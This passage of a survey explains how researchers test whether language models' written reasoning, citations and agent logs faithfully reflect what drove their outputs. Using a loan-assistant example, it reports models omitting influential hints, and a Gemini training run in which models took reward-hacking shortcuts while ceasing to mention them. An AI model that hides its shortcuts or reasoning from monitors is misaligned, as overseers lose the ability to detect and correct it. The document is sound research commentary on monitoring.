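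These percentages are less exact than they look, because someone has to decide what counts as a mention. Young reports that three methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than by chance.

It also matters whether people read the model's thinking text or only its final answer. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) likewise found that in 55.4% of cases only the thinking text mentioned the hint. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. Many of these cases would also fit a simpler explanation, that answers are short summaries and usually leave out how the model reached them. A word search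 also can't distinguish a model that relied on a hint from one that mentioned the hint and dismissed it. Either way, an applicant who reads only the lender's reply is likely to miss influences that the thinking text would reveal.

### Editing the written reasoning

A planted hint can reveal that a chain of thought leaves something out. Researchers test whether the model used the reasoning it did write by editing that reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied a lot between tasks, and it also varied with model size. A model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did.

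A large model may be able to answer an easy question immediately, and cutting its chain of thought short then changes nothing, however accurate the chain is. The result therefore doesn't mean that the 13-billion-parameter model described its reasoning more accurately. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which examined whether Lanham and colleagues' results apply to other models, hints at this problem in its title.

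An unchanged answer may also mean that the edit was too small. Suppose the chain of thought for the loan reads, "The applicant has worked at the same garage for six years. Card debts are more than 40% of income. Our limit is 40%, so refuse." Changing 40% to 10% in the second sentence gives the model a reason to approve the loan, but changing six years to five doesn't. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rated edits from 0, for a change that doesn't affect the argument, to 3, for one that clearly supports a different option. A language model did most of the rating, and its ratings correlated at 0.89 with a person's.

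They applied this scale to chains of thought from an earlier study, in which another model inserted a mistake into one step at a time. More than half of the edits scored only 0 or 1. For most of the models that wrote the chains, fewer than 10% scored 3. The earlier study's method relied on answers changing even after edits that gave no reason for a change, so its results may have understated the models' faithfulness.

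Le and colleagues then compared edits of equal strength to the reasoning and to the question. For Llama 3 8B on a set of school science questions, the shares of answers that changed were roughly as follows:

| Text edited | Edit that doesn't affect the argument | Edit that supports another option |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4% | 29% |
| Question | 15% | 84% |

The 29% suggests that this model often reached its answer without relying on the edited step. But the original question was still in the prompt, so the model could also have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without comment. When the question itself is edited, the model has no original to check against, so the two rows measure different things. Le and colleagues recommend comparing models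 only on the same kind of edit.

They also distinguish faithfulness from what these tests measure, which they call self-consistency. A model could change its answer whenever its stated reasoning changes and still compute the answer in a way the text doesn't describe. Confirming faithfulness requires examining the model's internals, as Anthropic did for the sum. The self-consistency tests need only text, so anyone who can give a model an edited chain of thought can run them.

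### Predicting the model's other answers

A good explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the lender's model gives card debts above 40% of income as its reason for refusing, a reader will expect it to approve the same letter with debts of 10%. Changing the letter and running the model again tests this. If the model still refuses, the explanation left out something important.

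Mayne and colleagues used this test in their study of 18 models. On balance, the explanations helped other models predict the answers, but some misled all of those models, and a reader cannot tell from the text of an explanation whether it is misleading. The rules that the model stated in Garnelo and Czarnecki's study often failed to match its own labels, so they would have misled a reader in the same way.

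Checking whether an explanation helps people predict a model's answers tests what an applicant wants from the explanation. It does not fully test faithfulness, because two different computations can give the same answers. Someone who wrongly believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying the 1 would still predict most of its sums correctly.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

The hints in these experiments can influence a model without appearing in its chain of thought, because reading "the answer is A" takes no reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to reason in writing from its tendency to do so, which may change. The need arises because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform before it writes a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the chain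 of thought serves as its working memory.

METR tested whether chains of thought are more informative when the model needs them. It collected 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are much harder to guess than one of four options. For each model, it kept only the problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. It then supplied clues that ranged from the plain answer to puzzles. One clue was a fake email exchange containing a riddle, and the model had to add 4 to the riddle's answer. If the model got the mathematics problem right after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

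METR used a strict and a relaxed definition of faithfulness. The strict one requires the chain of thought to mention the clue. The relaxed one also accepts a chain that shows every major step of working out the clue, even if it misstates where the numbers came from. For example, a chain that attributes 8 times 2 to a dream and then adds 7 to get 23 meets only the relaxed definition.

The models were unreliable under the strict definition, even with difficult clues. Under the relaxed definition, they were almost always faithful when they needed written reasoning to solve the clue. METR found only three plausibly unfaithful runs among 21,272 of this kind. A separate language model, which saw the problem and the chain of thought but no clue, detected 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used the clue. It did nearly as well with the simplest clues, probably because it is hard to fake a convincing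 solution to a problem one can't solve.

The detector also raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the runs that contained no clue. Suppose a lender used a similar detector for a forbidden shortcut that occurs in 10 of every 1,000 decisions. It would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 38 decisions that didn't use the shortcut. That may be acceptable if a person reviews every flagged case, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that the shortcut was used.

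The experiment's artificial setup probably improved its results. The models tended to ignore the clues unless METR forcefully instructed them to use them, and this instruction may have made the models mention the clues more often. The runs with and without clues also used different problems, which could have made the runs easier to tell apart.

The result may not cover the influence of an applicant's ethnic group, which would worry the applicant most. METR warns that a chain of thought may reveal nothing about simple behaviour, such as considering a protected characteristic when reviewing a résumé. Similarly, a model doesn't need several written steps to infer an applicant's ethnic group from a name. Written reasoning is better evidence for long calculations and plans, such as working out a repayment schedule or finding a way around a security check.

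### How training changes what models write

Developers can also make chains of thought less informative by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever earns a good grade. Models often find shortcuts that earn the grade without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, they discourage mentioning the shortcut as well as taking it. The model can then avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its written reasoning.

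In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

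If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the words in the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

This was a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. In a similar run that Google did with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

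Korbak and colleagues had warned of this in 2025, along with several less direct pressures. Rewarding shorter reasoning may lead a model to leave out important steps. Training that grades only final answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. If users can see the chains of thought, a developer might train the model to make them look better. They recommended that developers measure how informative the written reasoning is and publish the results.

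OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that some of their newer models already reveal less of their reasoning in writing. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that outside safety researchers had noticed this in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 warning, cautioned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

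A change in design may be part of the reason. According to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. This generally means running some layers several times before writing the next token, so the model can take more steps in a row without writing anything. METR's reassuring result applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing, and there may be fewer such tasks for a model with recurrent depth.

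## The parts around the model: instructions, documents, tools and filters

The applicant's letter is only part of the text from which a language model computes its reply, and the applicant may not receive that reply unchanged. Suppose the lender has built the model into a loan assistant. A refusal might come about like this:

1. The assistant's software begins the prompt with instructions the applicant never sees, such as "Assess the application under the attached policy. If in doubt, refuse."
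2. It adds a note from an earlier conversation, in which the applicant asked what happens after a missed payment.
3. It searches the lender's policy documents and pastes the best matches into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. One match is a policy from 2023 that limits card debts to 40% of income. The lender has since raised the limit to 50%, but nobody deleted the old file.
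4. It adds the letter and sends everything to a particular version of the model, with settings that control how randomly the model picks its tokens.
5. The model requests the applicant's credit record. A tool fetches it and adds the result to the prompt: card debts of $22,880, or 44% of income.
6. The model writes a refusal that mentions the debts and the divorce.
7. An output filter deletes the sentence about the divorce.
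8. A loan officer reads the letter and signs it.

A model explanation explains an output by the model's input and internal computation, while a system explanation explains an outcome by all the parts that produced it, including the people. In this case, the 40% limit was in the prompt, so a model explanation could show that the model relied on it, but not that the limit was out of date or why the search returned the old file.

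Other causes are even harder to find by studying the model. The model may approve the loan in a draft that mentions a divorce, but the filter may replace every such draft with a standard refusal. A faithful account of the model's computation would then explain an approval that the applicant never received. The tool might also fetch the record of someone else with the same name, and the model would reason correctly from the wrong person's debts. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, point out that interpretability tools don't show which memories a system stored, retrieved or ignored.

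### Replacing one part at a time

The lender can test a suspected cause by replacing one part, keeping the others fixed, and running the assistant again. Because the model samples its tokens, each version needs several runs. In this invented example, the assistant originally refuses the application in 9 of 10 runs. It refuses in 2 of 10 when the lender replaces the old policy with the current one, and in 8 of 10 when the lender keeps the old policy but uses a different model.

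The old document is therefore the main cause. If it made no difference, a gap as large as 9 against 2 would occur by chance only about once in 180 such tests. The gap between 9 and 8 is no evidence that the choice of model matters at all. Measuring small effects takes many more runs, so suppose that the lender does them, confirms these rates and also tries both changes together:

| Refusals per 10 runs | Original model | Different model |
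|---|---|---|
| 2023 policy | 9 | 8 |
| Current policy | 2 | 5 |

The new document alone removes seven refusals and the new model alone removes one, but both changes together remove only four, leaving five. Perhaps the new document asks for payslips, which the applicant didn't attach, and the new model enforces this more strictly. Changing the model prevents one refusal under the old document and causes three under the new one, so it has no single effect to add to the document's. Shapley values would give the document −5 and the model +1. These add up to the total change of −4, but they don't show that the lender should replace the document and keep the old model.

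Effects also don't add up when two parts do the same job. If the hidden instructions repeat the policy's 40% limit, replacing only the policy or rewriting only the instructions may change nothing. A part can therefore influence the output even if a test that changes only that part finds no effect.

Zhu and colleagues argue more generally against using SHAP on the parts of such a system. SHAP needs a result for every subset of parts, but most subsets don't form a working system. The parts also depend on each other, so their contributions multiply. If the search finds the right policy 90% of the time and the model then applies it correctly 80% of the time, the assistant is right in 72% of cases. If either part is removed, it is never right, so each seems to deserve credit for the whole 72%. Replacing parts instead of removing them avoids unworkable subsets, because an assistant with last year's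 policy still runs, but the parts still depend on each other.

### Which retrieved text led to the answer

A lender may have pasted hundreds of sentences into the prompt, too many to replace one by one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME to this problem. Their method removes random sets of sentences from the retrieved text and fits a weighted sum to the resulting probabilities of a chosen statement in the reply:

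$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the method kept sentence $i$ and 0 if it removed it, $p(v)$ is the probability of the statement, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score. Suppose removing the sentence with the 40% limit lowers the probability of "we must refuse" from 0.90 to 0.20. The left side falls from 2.20 to −1.39, so the sentence scores about 3.6. The fitting procedure also penalises large scores, which sets most of them to zero. This suits retrieved text, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also keeps the number of runs low.

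In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a weighted sum worked well. A weighted sum would work badly for two sentences that both state the 40% limit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and news summaries with two small models. With 32 runs, the method matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. Attention-based scores came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. When the retrieved text contained a hidden malicious instruction, the method gave that instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

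The method needs either token probabilities or a scalarizer that compares whole replies. It scores only text that reached the prompt, so if the search had missed the current policy, the method could not have scored its absence.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens, such as the "40" in "40%". It stores every token of the retrieved text with a vector that represents the words before it. For a token in the reply, it finds the stored tokens with the most similar preceding words and checks whether they match the reply token. Shapley values for this kind of lookup can be computed exactly without trying every subset.

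However, the values are exact only for the lookup, not for the language model that wrote the reply. TokenShapley is good at finding text that matches the reply. On questions about Wikipedia pages, it was slightly better than ContextCite with 64 runs at finding the passages that people had marked as the answer (F1 of 0.417 against 0.405). But ContextCite was better at finding text that affected the reply. Removing its highest-scoring sentences from news articles lowered the log probability of Llama-3's summary by 1.38, compared with 1.01 for TokenShapley's.

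*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (August 2026) trains two networks to explain a language model's replies. The first learns to distinguish the model's real pairs of prompt and reply from mismatched ones. The second learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a chosen sentence of the reply. Training takes 20,000 calls to the language model, and explanations after that take none. LIME needs up to 1,000 calls per prompt, and at that maximum the new method uses fewer calls in total after 20 prompts.

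To test it, the researchers had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They measured how well a chosen sentence survived when the model saw only the selected facts, and subtracted how well it survived without them. A larger gap is better:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, using only text output | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| New method | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model's own ranking of the facts | 0.066 | 0.289 |
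| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The new method came close to LIME with much less computation per explanation. It beat the model's own ranking for Llama but not for Gemma. Each network is specific to one model and one task, so a lender that switched models would probably have to train the networks again.

### Citations that support a claim without having caused it

Many assistants cite their documents. The loan assistant might write, "Card debts may not exceed 40% of income [2]", where [2] is the old policy. A reader who opens the document finds the limit there, so the citation is correct. But 40% may be a common limit in the model's training data, and the model might have written it without the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced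 it. If the lender raises the limit in document 2 to 50%, a model that relies on its training may keep writing 40%.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models answered from retrieved passages or from their training. They replaced a fact in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original fact, it was drawing on its training. This happened in 1.2% of the decidable cases for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of six models, and in 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. The highest rate was 15.7%, for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from training still carried a citation, so readers could rarely have identified these answers by a missing citation.

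The rates depend on how far the new fact is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date changed by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it changed by 120 to 200 years. An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the rates.

The usual way to check a citation is to ask another model whether the passage supports the claim. In this experiment, such checks did no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the passages from answers based on training. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from training picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good explanation for ordinary use, where even a perfect check would find nothing wrong, but it doesn't explain their result. They had removed the original fact from the passages, so the cited passage contradicted the answer, which a good check should have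 detected.

Removing passages worked only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67. If a model would give the same answer without a passage, removing it changes little, whether or not the model originally used it. Comparing the probability of the disputed token with and without the retrieved text worked best, with an average AUC of 0.79. Abbas and colleagues consider even this too inaccurate to act on. The comparison measures what the model could have answered from training, which may differ from what the model relied on.

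In a different, earlier test, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into another passage and checked whether the citation moved there. For the large model Command R+, the citation moved in 57% of cases when the other passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and found lower rates for relevant passages: 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards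 for correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cited each passage without the added words. This showed that a result from another version of the test was misleading. In that version, 79% to 90% of citations seemed to follow the added words, but the model had already cited all of those passages for other sentences. For relevant but uncited passages, the rate without added words was zero, so this control can't explain why their results are so far below 57%. The different model and scoring method may explain it. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the altered passage may be innocent. The passage does contain the added words, so the model may be following the instruction to cite, though clumsily.

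Even a document's layout can affect whether it gets cited. *CITECHOICE* (2026) turned the prose of 113 documents into lists without changing a word and estimated an effect of 6.7 percentage points on citation.

A document can also influence the answer without being cited. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) took a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality and removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing any of seven uncited documents changed the output, while removing one of the cited documents had only a weak effect. But their score mostly counts changed words, so a rephrased answer looks like influence. They also set the threshold for influence at the median score or higher, so about half of the documents usually count as influential by design.

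*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) describes a fairer test of a system's citations, which compares removing the cited material with removing the same amount of uncited material that the system could plausibly have retrieved. If accuracy falls equally in both cases, the loss comes from having less material, not from losing what the system cited.

### Who can see what

Different people hold the evidence for an explanation. If the lender rents its model, access might look like this:

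| Who | What they can see | What they can change and run again |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, activations and the prompts it receives | The model |
| Lender | Instructions, documents, memory, tool results and filter | Everything except the inside of the model |
| Applicant | The letter and the final reply | The letter |

Researchers sort explanation methods by the access they need. White-box methods use activations or gradients, gray-box methods use token probabilities, and black-box methods use only text. A lender can use black-box methods, and gray-box methods if the provider returns token probabilities. Black-box methods usually require control over the whole prompt, which an applicant does not have.

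In the loan example, the provider could trace the word "refuse" to the 40% limit but wouldn't know that the lender had changed its policy. The lender could find the cause in 20 runs without seeing a single weight. The applicant could at most send altered letters, and might learn that lower debts would have led to an approval. That would be a correct counterfactual, but it would suggest that the applicant should pay off debt, when under the current policy the debts were already low enough. (Whether the lender has to tell the applicant more is a legal question.)

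A lender that runs an open model on its own computers can see the weights and the documents, but it still needs records of what the assistant used on the day of the refusal, including the model version and the retrieved passages. Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of their intermediate steps.

### Treating the model as a sealed part

A system explanation can treat the model as a component with known inputs and outputs but unknown workings. One objection is that this leaves the model's own behavior unexplained. For example, saying that the old policy caused the refusal doesn't explain how the model got from the policy to a refusal, or why it approved the loan in one run out of ten.

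In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied activations from one run into the other to find which parts of the model controlled citation. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that the process that triggers a citation may be partly separate from the one that produces the answer. Amplifying the relevant parts by 20% produced more than 90% of the missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Tests that only compare documents and answers could not have found this mechanism, though the study covers one model and mostly very simple questions.

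The sealed explanation is enough for the outdated policy, because the lender wants to know what to fix, and replacing the document largely fixes the problem. When the limit is 40%, the lender would also want the model to refuse an applicant with debts of 44%, so the model's part in the refusal needs no further explanation. Replacement tests have the practical advantage of measuring every part in the same unit, refusals per ten runs. Zhu and colleagues note that explanations of separate components are hard to combine, because one may highlight words while another lists actions.

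An explanation that treats the model as sealed is not enough if the assistant treats two applicants differently when their debts, documents and instructions are the same and only their names differ. The lender can establish this from outside by swapping the names and running both letters many times. Replacing the model may remove the difference. But to find out whether the model inferred ethnicity from the name, or whether the same inference affects untested letters, the lender has to examine the model itself.

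## When the outcome is a sequence of actions

The loan assistant consulted one tool and wrote one letter. Many newer systems leave more of the work to the model. An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, and sees the result before it chooses the next one. Chaduvula and colleagues call the whole course of a task, from the first state to the last, its trajectory:

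$$s_0\to a_0\to o_0\to s_1\to\cdots\to s_T$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, such as its plan and stored notes, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $o_t$ is the observation it gets back. The log of these states, actions and observations is called an execution trace.

Suppose the lender replaces its assistant with an agent, which handles the same application like this:

| Step | Action | Observation |
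|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the letter | Income of about $52,000 a year |
| 2 | Fetch the credit record | Card debts of $22,880 |
| 3 | Fetch payroll data | "income: 4,333" |
| 4 | Look up the current policy | Card debts may not exceed 50% of annual income |
| 5 | Divide debts by income | 528% |
| 6 | Compare the result with the limit | Over the limit |
| 7 | Send a refusal | Delivered |

The payroll system reports monthly income but doesn't label it as monthly, and the agent divided the debts by one month's pay. The correct ratio is 44%, so the agent should have approved the loan.

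An attribution method applied to the last step would probably give most of the credit to "528%". That would be correct, but the lender needs to know where the 528% came from and why the agent didn't detect that it contradicted the letter. People usually ask which input mattered to a classifier's output, but for an agent they want to know which step went wrong and why no later step corrected the error.

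*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds the question of when the failure became inevitable. In the example this was step 7, because the agent could have recalculated at any point before it sent the letter. A traditional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can fail without one, as in the example, where every tool call succeeded.

### Finding the step that went wrong

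Researchers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. A common test is the Who&When benchmark, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes as 184 failed trajectories from two systems built on GPT-4o. Each comes with a label for the earliest decisive error. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked language models to find that step in short logs, with nine steps on average, and in long ones, with 29:

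| Model | Correct step, short logs | Correct step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |

Picking a step at random would be right roughly 11% of the time in the short logs and 3% in the long ones, so the models did much better than chance. They were still wrong about most of the long logs. The percentages imply only 28 long logs, so the best and worst models in that column differ by four logs. Many of these systems contain several agents with different roles, and naming the responsible agent was easier than picking the step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs.

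Specialised methods have helped, but newer models have caught up with some of them. *FALAT* (2026) searches a log by following the dependencies between steps, and found the right step in 46.0% of short logs and 29.1% of long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model it compared without such a search, reached 38.8% and 18.9%. With a plain prompt, several models in the table did better than FALAT, although the two studies may not have used exactly the same logs.

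A model may also contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of the small model Qwen 7B. It found the right step in 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best of three ways of asking the model directly. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because it learned from labelled logs from the same benchmark and could have picked up patterns in where errors occur. The researchers also strengthened the link between the attention heads that located the error and those that wrote the answer. This raised the model's own accuracy to 30%, which is better evidence that the model had information it wasn't using.

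All these scores treat a single step as the correct answer for each failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) says that the fatal error typically comes from one early decision among dozens or hundreds of steps. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) objects that several steps can cause a failure together and that the labels are inherently ambiguous. To be sure that a step was decisive, an annotator would have to know what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly there, and usually can't find out.

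In the loan example, the agent first goes wrong at step 5, where it treats 4,333 as a year's income. But a check against the letter at step 6 would also have prevented the refusal, and so would a clearer label in the payroll system. A benchmark that accepts only "step 5" would mark the other two answers wrong, although relabelling the payroll field may be the easiest fix.

### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

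Researchers can also look for what failed runs have in common, rather than for a single step. Chaduvula and colleagues did this in a February 2026 study, which also tested the older attribution methods. They conclude that attribution gives stable results for a classifier but can't reliably diagnose an agent's failures, while an evaluation based on execution traces can.

The classifier experiment used online job advertisements and two models that sorted them into IT jobs and other jobs. The researchers altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the ranking of the most influential words stayed the same. Even in this easy case, stability depended a lot on the model, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 for logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

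For the agents, they collected traces of o4-mini on 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and of GPT-4.1 on 33 tasks that required browsing the web. GPT-5 then read each trace and judged whether the agent had broken any of six rules. It was not told whether the run had succeeded. These are the results for the airline tasks:

| Problem flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs |
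|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Acted against the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Departed from its plan | 21% | 13% |
| Did not notice or recover from an error | 68% | 68% |
| Chose an unsuitable tool | 26% | 29% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

An agent loses track of state when its plan or memory no longer matches the situation, for instance when it relies on a condition that has changed. Runs flagged for this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for other runs. Chaduvula and colleagues write that losing track of state "reduces success probability by 49%", which is the relative difference between the two rates. But this is a correlation and doesn't establish that losing track of state causes failure, because a difficult task could both confuse the agent and make it fail for some other reason.

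The sample is also small, with the percentages corresponding to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. If the flag had nothing to do with success, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. With six independent categories, at least one such gap would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Nine of the 19 failures had no such flag, so losing track of state can't be the whole explanation.

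The run counts don't match either. All the flag rates imply 31 successes, but the study's table of runs lists 28 successes and 22 failures. If three of the 31 successes were really failures, the gap of 33 percentage points could be anywhere from 24 to 48, depending on how many of those three runs had the flag, but the direction of the result would stay the same.

The web tasks provide even less evidence, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. GPT-5 flagged an unsuitable choice of tool, which the study treats as a decisive mistake, in 48% of the failed runs and in neither successful run. If these flags were unrelated to success, there would still be a 29% chance that neither successful run was flagged. GPT-5 also flagged both successful runs for acting against the goal.

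Hiding the outcome from GPT-5 was a sensible precaution, but a trace can still reveal it, for example by ending with an angry customer. GPT-5 might then look harder for problems in runs that seem to have failed. The study doesn't compare the flags with human judgments. It also describes losing track of state as an accumulation of small errors over many steps, but one yes-or-no flag per run doesn't record timing.

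In a final experiment, Chaduvula and colleagues tried to connect the two approaches. They reduced each airline run to its six flags, fitted a logistic regression to predict success from them, and calculated SHAP values. Acting against the goal (0.473), losing track of state (0.422) and using a tool incorrectly (0.415) had the largest average effects. The third result is surprising because incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs. The averages ignore the sign of each effect, so the ranking doesn't show whether incorrect tool use tended to raise or lower the predicted chance of success.

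They conclude that SHAP can summarise many runs but can't show where a particular one failed. This is true of their experiment, but they had reduced each run to six flags, which removed the order of its steps, so no method could have found the faulty step. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same failed runs with known errors. An attribution method could, for example, remove one observation at a time and rerun the agent. The study doesn't include such a test. It reports stability scores for job advertisements and flag rates for agents.

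They recommend that every explanation come with the evidence it refers to and some check of its reliability, and this recommendation doesn't depend on these numbers. For an agent, the evidence would include tool calls, their results and changes in the agent's state, and the check might be a replay of the run.

### Checking each action against the log

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, developed a method at Sapienza University of Rome that links every statement in an explanation to a place in the log. It is meant for users as well as developers, and it works as follows:

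1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of steps and separates what the agent wrote from what the tools returned.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that can be checked one by one. For the loan, these might be to confirm the applicant's annual income, find the card debts, find the current limit and compare the debts with it.
3. At each step, the language model answers three questions about each requirement. Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled? Does anything the agent itself wrote support it? Does anything that came back from outside support it? Each "yes" must point to an entry in the log.
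4. Ordinary code rejects pointers to entries that don't exist or are of the wrong kind. An optional check tests whether the cited text really supports the requirement.
5. Code compares the three answers and assigns a label.
6. A language model turns the resulting record into an explanation of each step and a short summary. Its instructions forbid it to add anything that isn't in the record.

Three yes-or-no answers allow eight combinations:

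| Agent treats it as settled | Agent's own text supports it | Outside evidence supports it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

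The last four are mismatches between what the agent did and what it had evidence for. In the loan example, suppose one requirement is to confirm the annual income from payroll data. The agent calculates as if this were settled, but nothing in "income: 4,333" shows that the figure is annual. The method should therefore label the requirement "ungrounded", which would show the lender where the mistake is.

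The method would miss the mistake if the payroll field wrongly contained "annual income: 4,333", because the requirement would then count as externally grounded. It could also miss the mistake if the agent had written "4,333 is the annual income" in its notes. It would then label the requirement "self grounded", which it doesn't treat as a mismatch, even though the agent's only evidence would be its own assertion. Vineis and colleagues state that the method examines how the agent reached its answer and doesn't judge whether the answer is right.

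They tested it on 548 traces of agents that answered questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. The questions came from two benchmarks, GAIA and HotpotQA, and the traces came from three kinds of agent. For 32 of them, a person read the log and filled in the same kind of record by hand. The fidelity score is the share of entries in the person's record that the method reproduced without any error, including in the pointers.

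The method scored 0.816 on average, with scores ranging from 0.64 to 0.90 across agents. When the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filled in the whole record in one attempt, it scored 0.061, and 74% of its records scored zero. That score is so low partly because the scoring was strict and the form was complicated. So this small model does much better when the work is split into steps and code checks the results, but a stronger model might need less help.

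People who compared the final explanations with the logs rated all 32 of the method's explanations as at least partly faithful. They judged 46% of the explanations that the language model wrote directly from the logs to be unfaithful. They found 97% of the method's explanations satisfactory, compared with 31% of the direct ones. The direct approach also produced no explanation for 99 of the 548 traces, even after up to 20 attempts. Some logs were too long for the free version of Gemini that the researchers used.

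Vineis and colleagues also had a language model, Muse Spark 1.2, rate the explanations, and it was more lenient than the human raters. Of 23 explanations written directly from the log, people found 22% satisfactory overall, while the model found 83% satisfactory. The model judged faithfulness better when it could compare an explanation with the method's structured record, and then identified 14 of the 16 explanations that people had judged unfaithful. This leniency is a reason for caution about GPT-5's flags in the Vector Institute study, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

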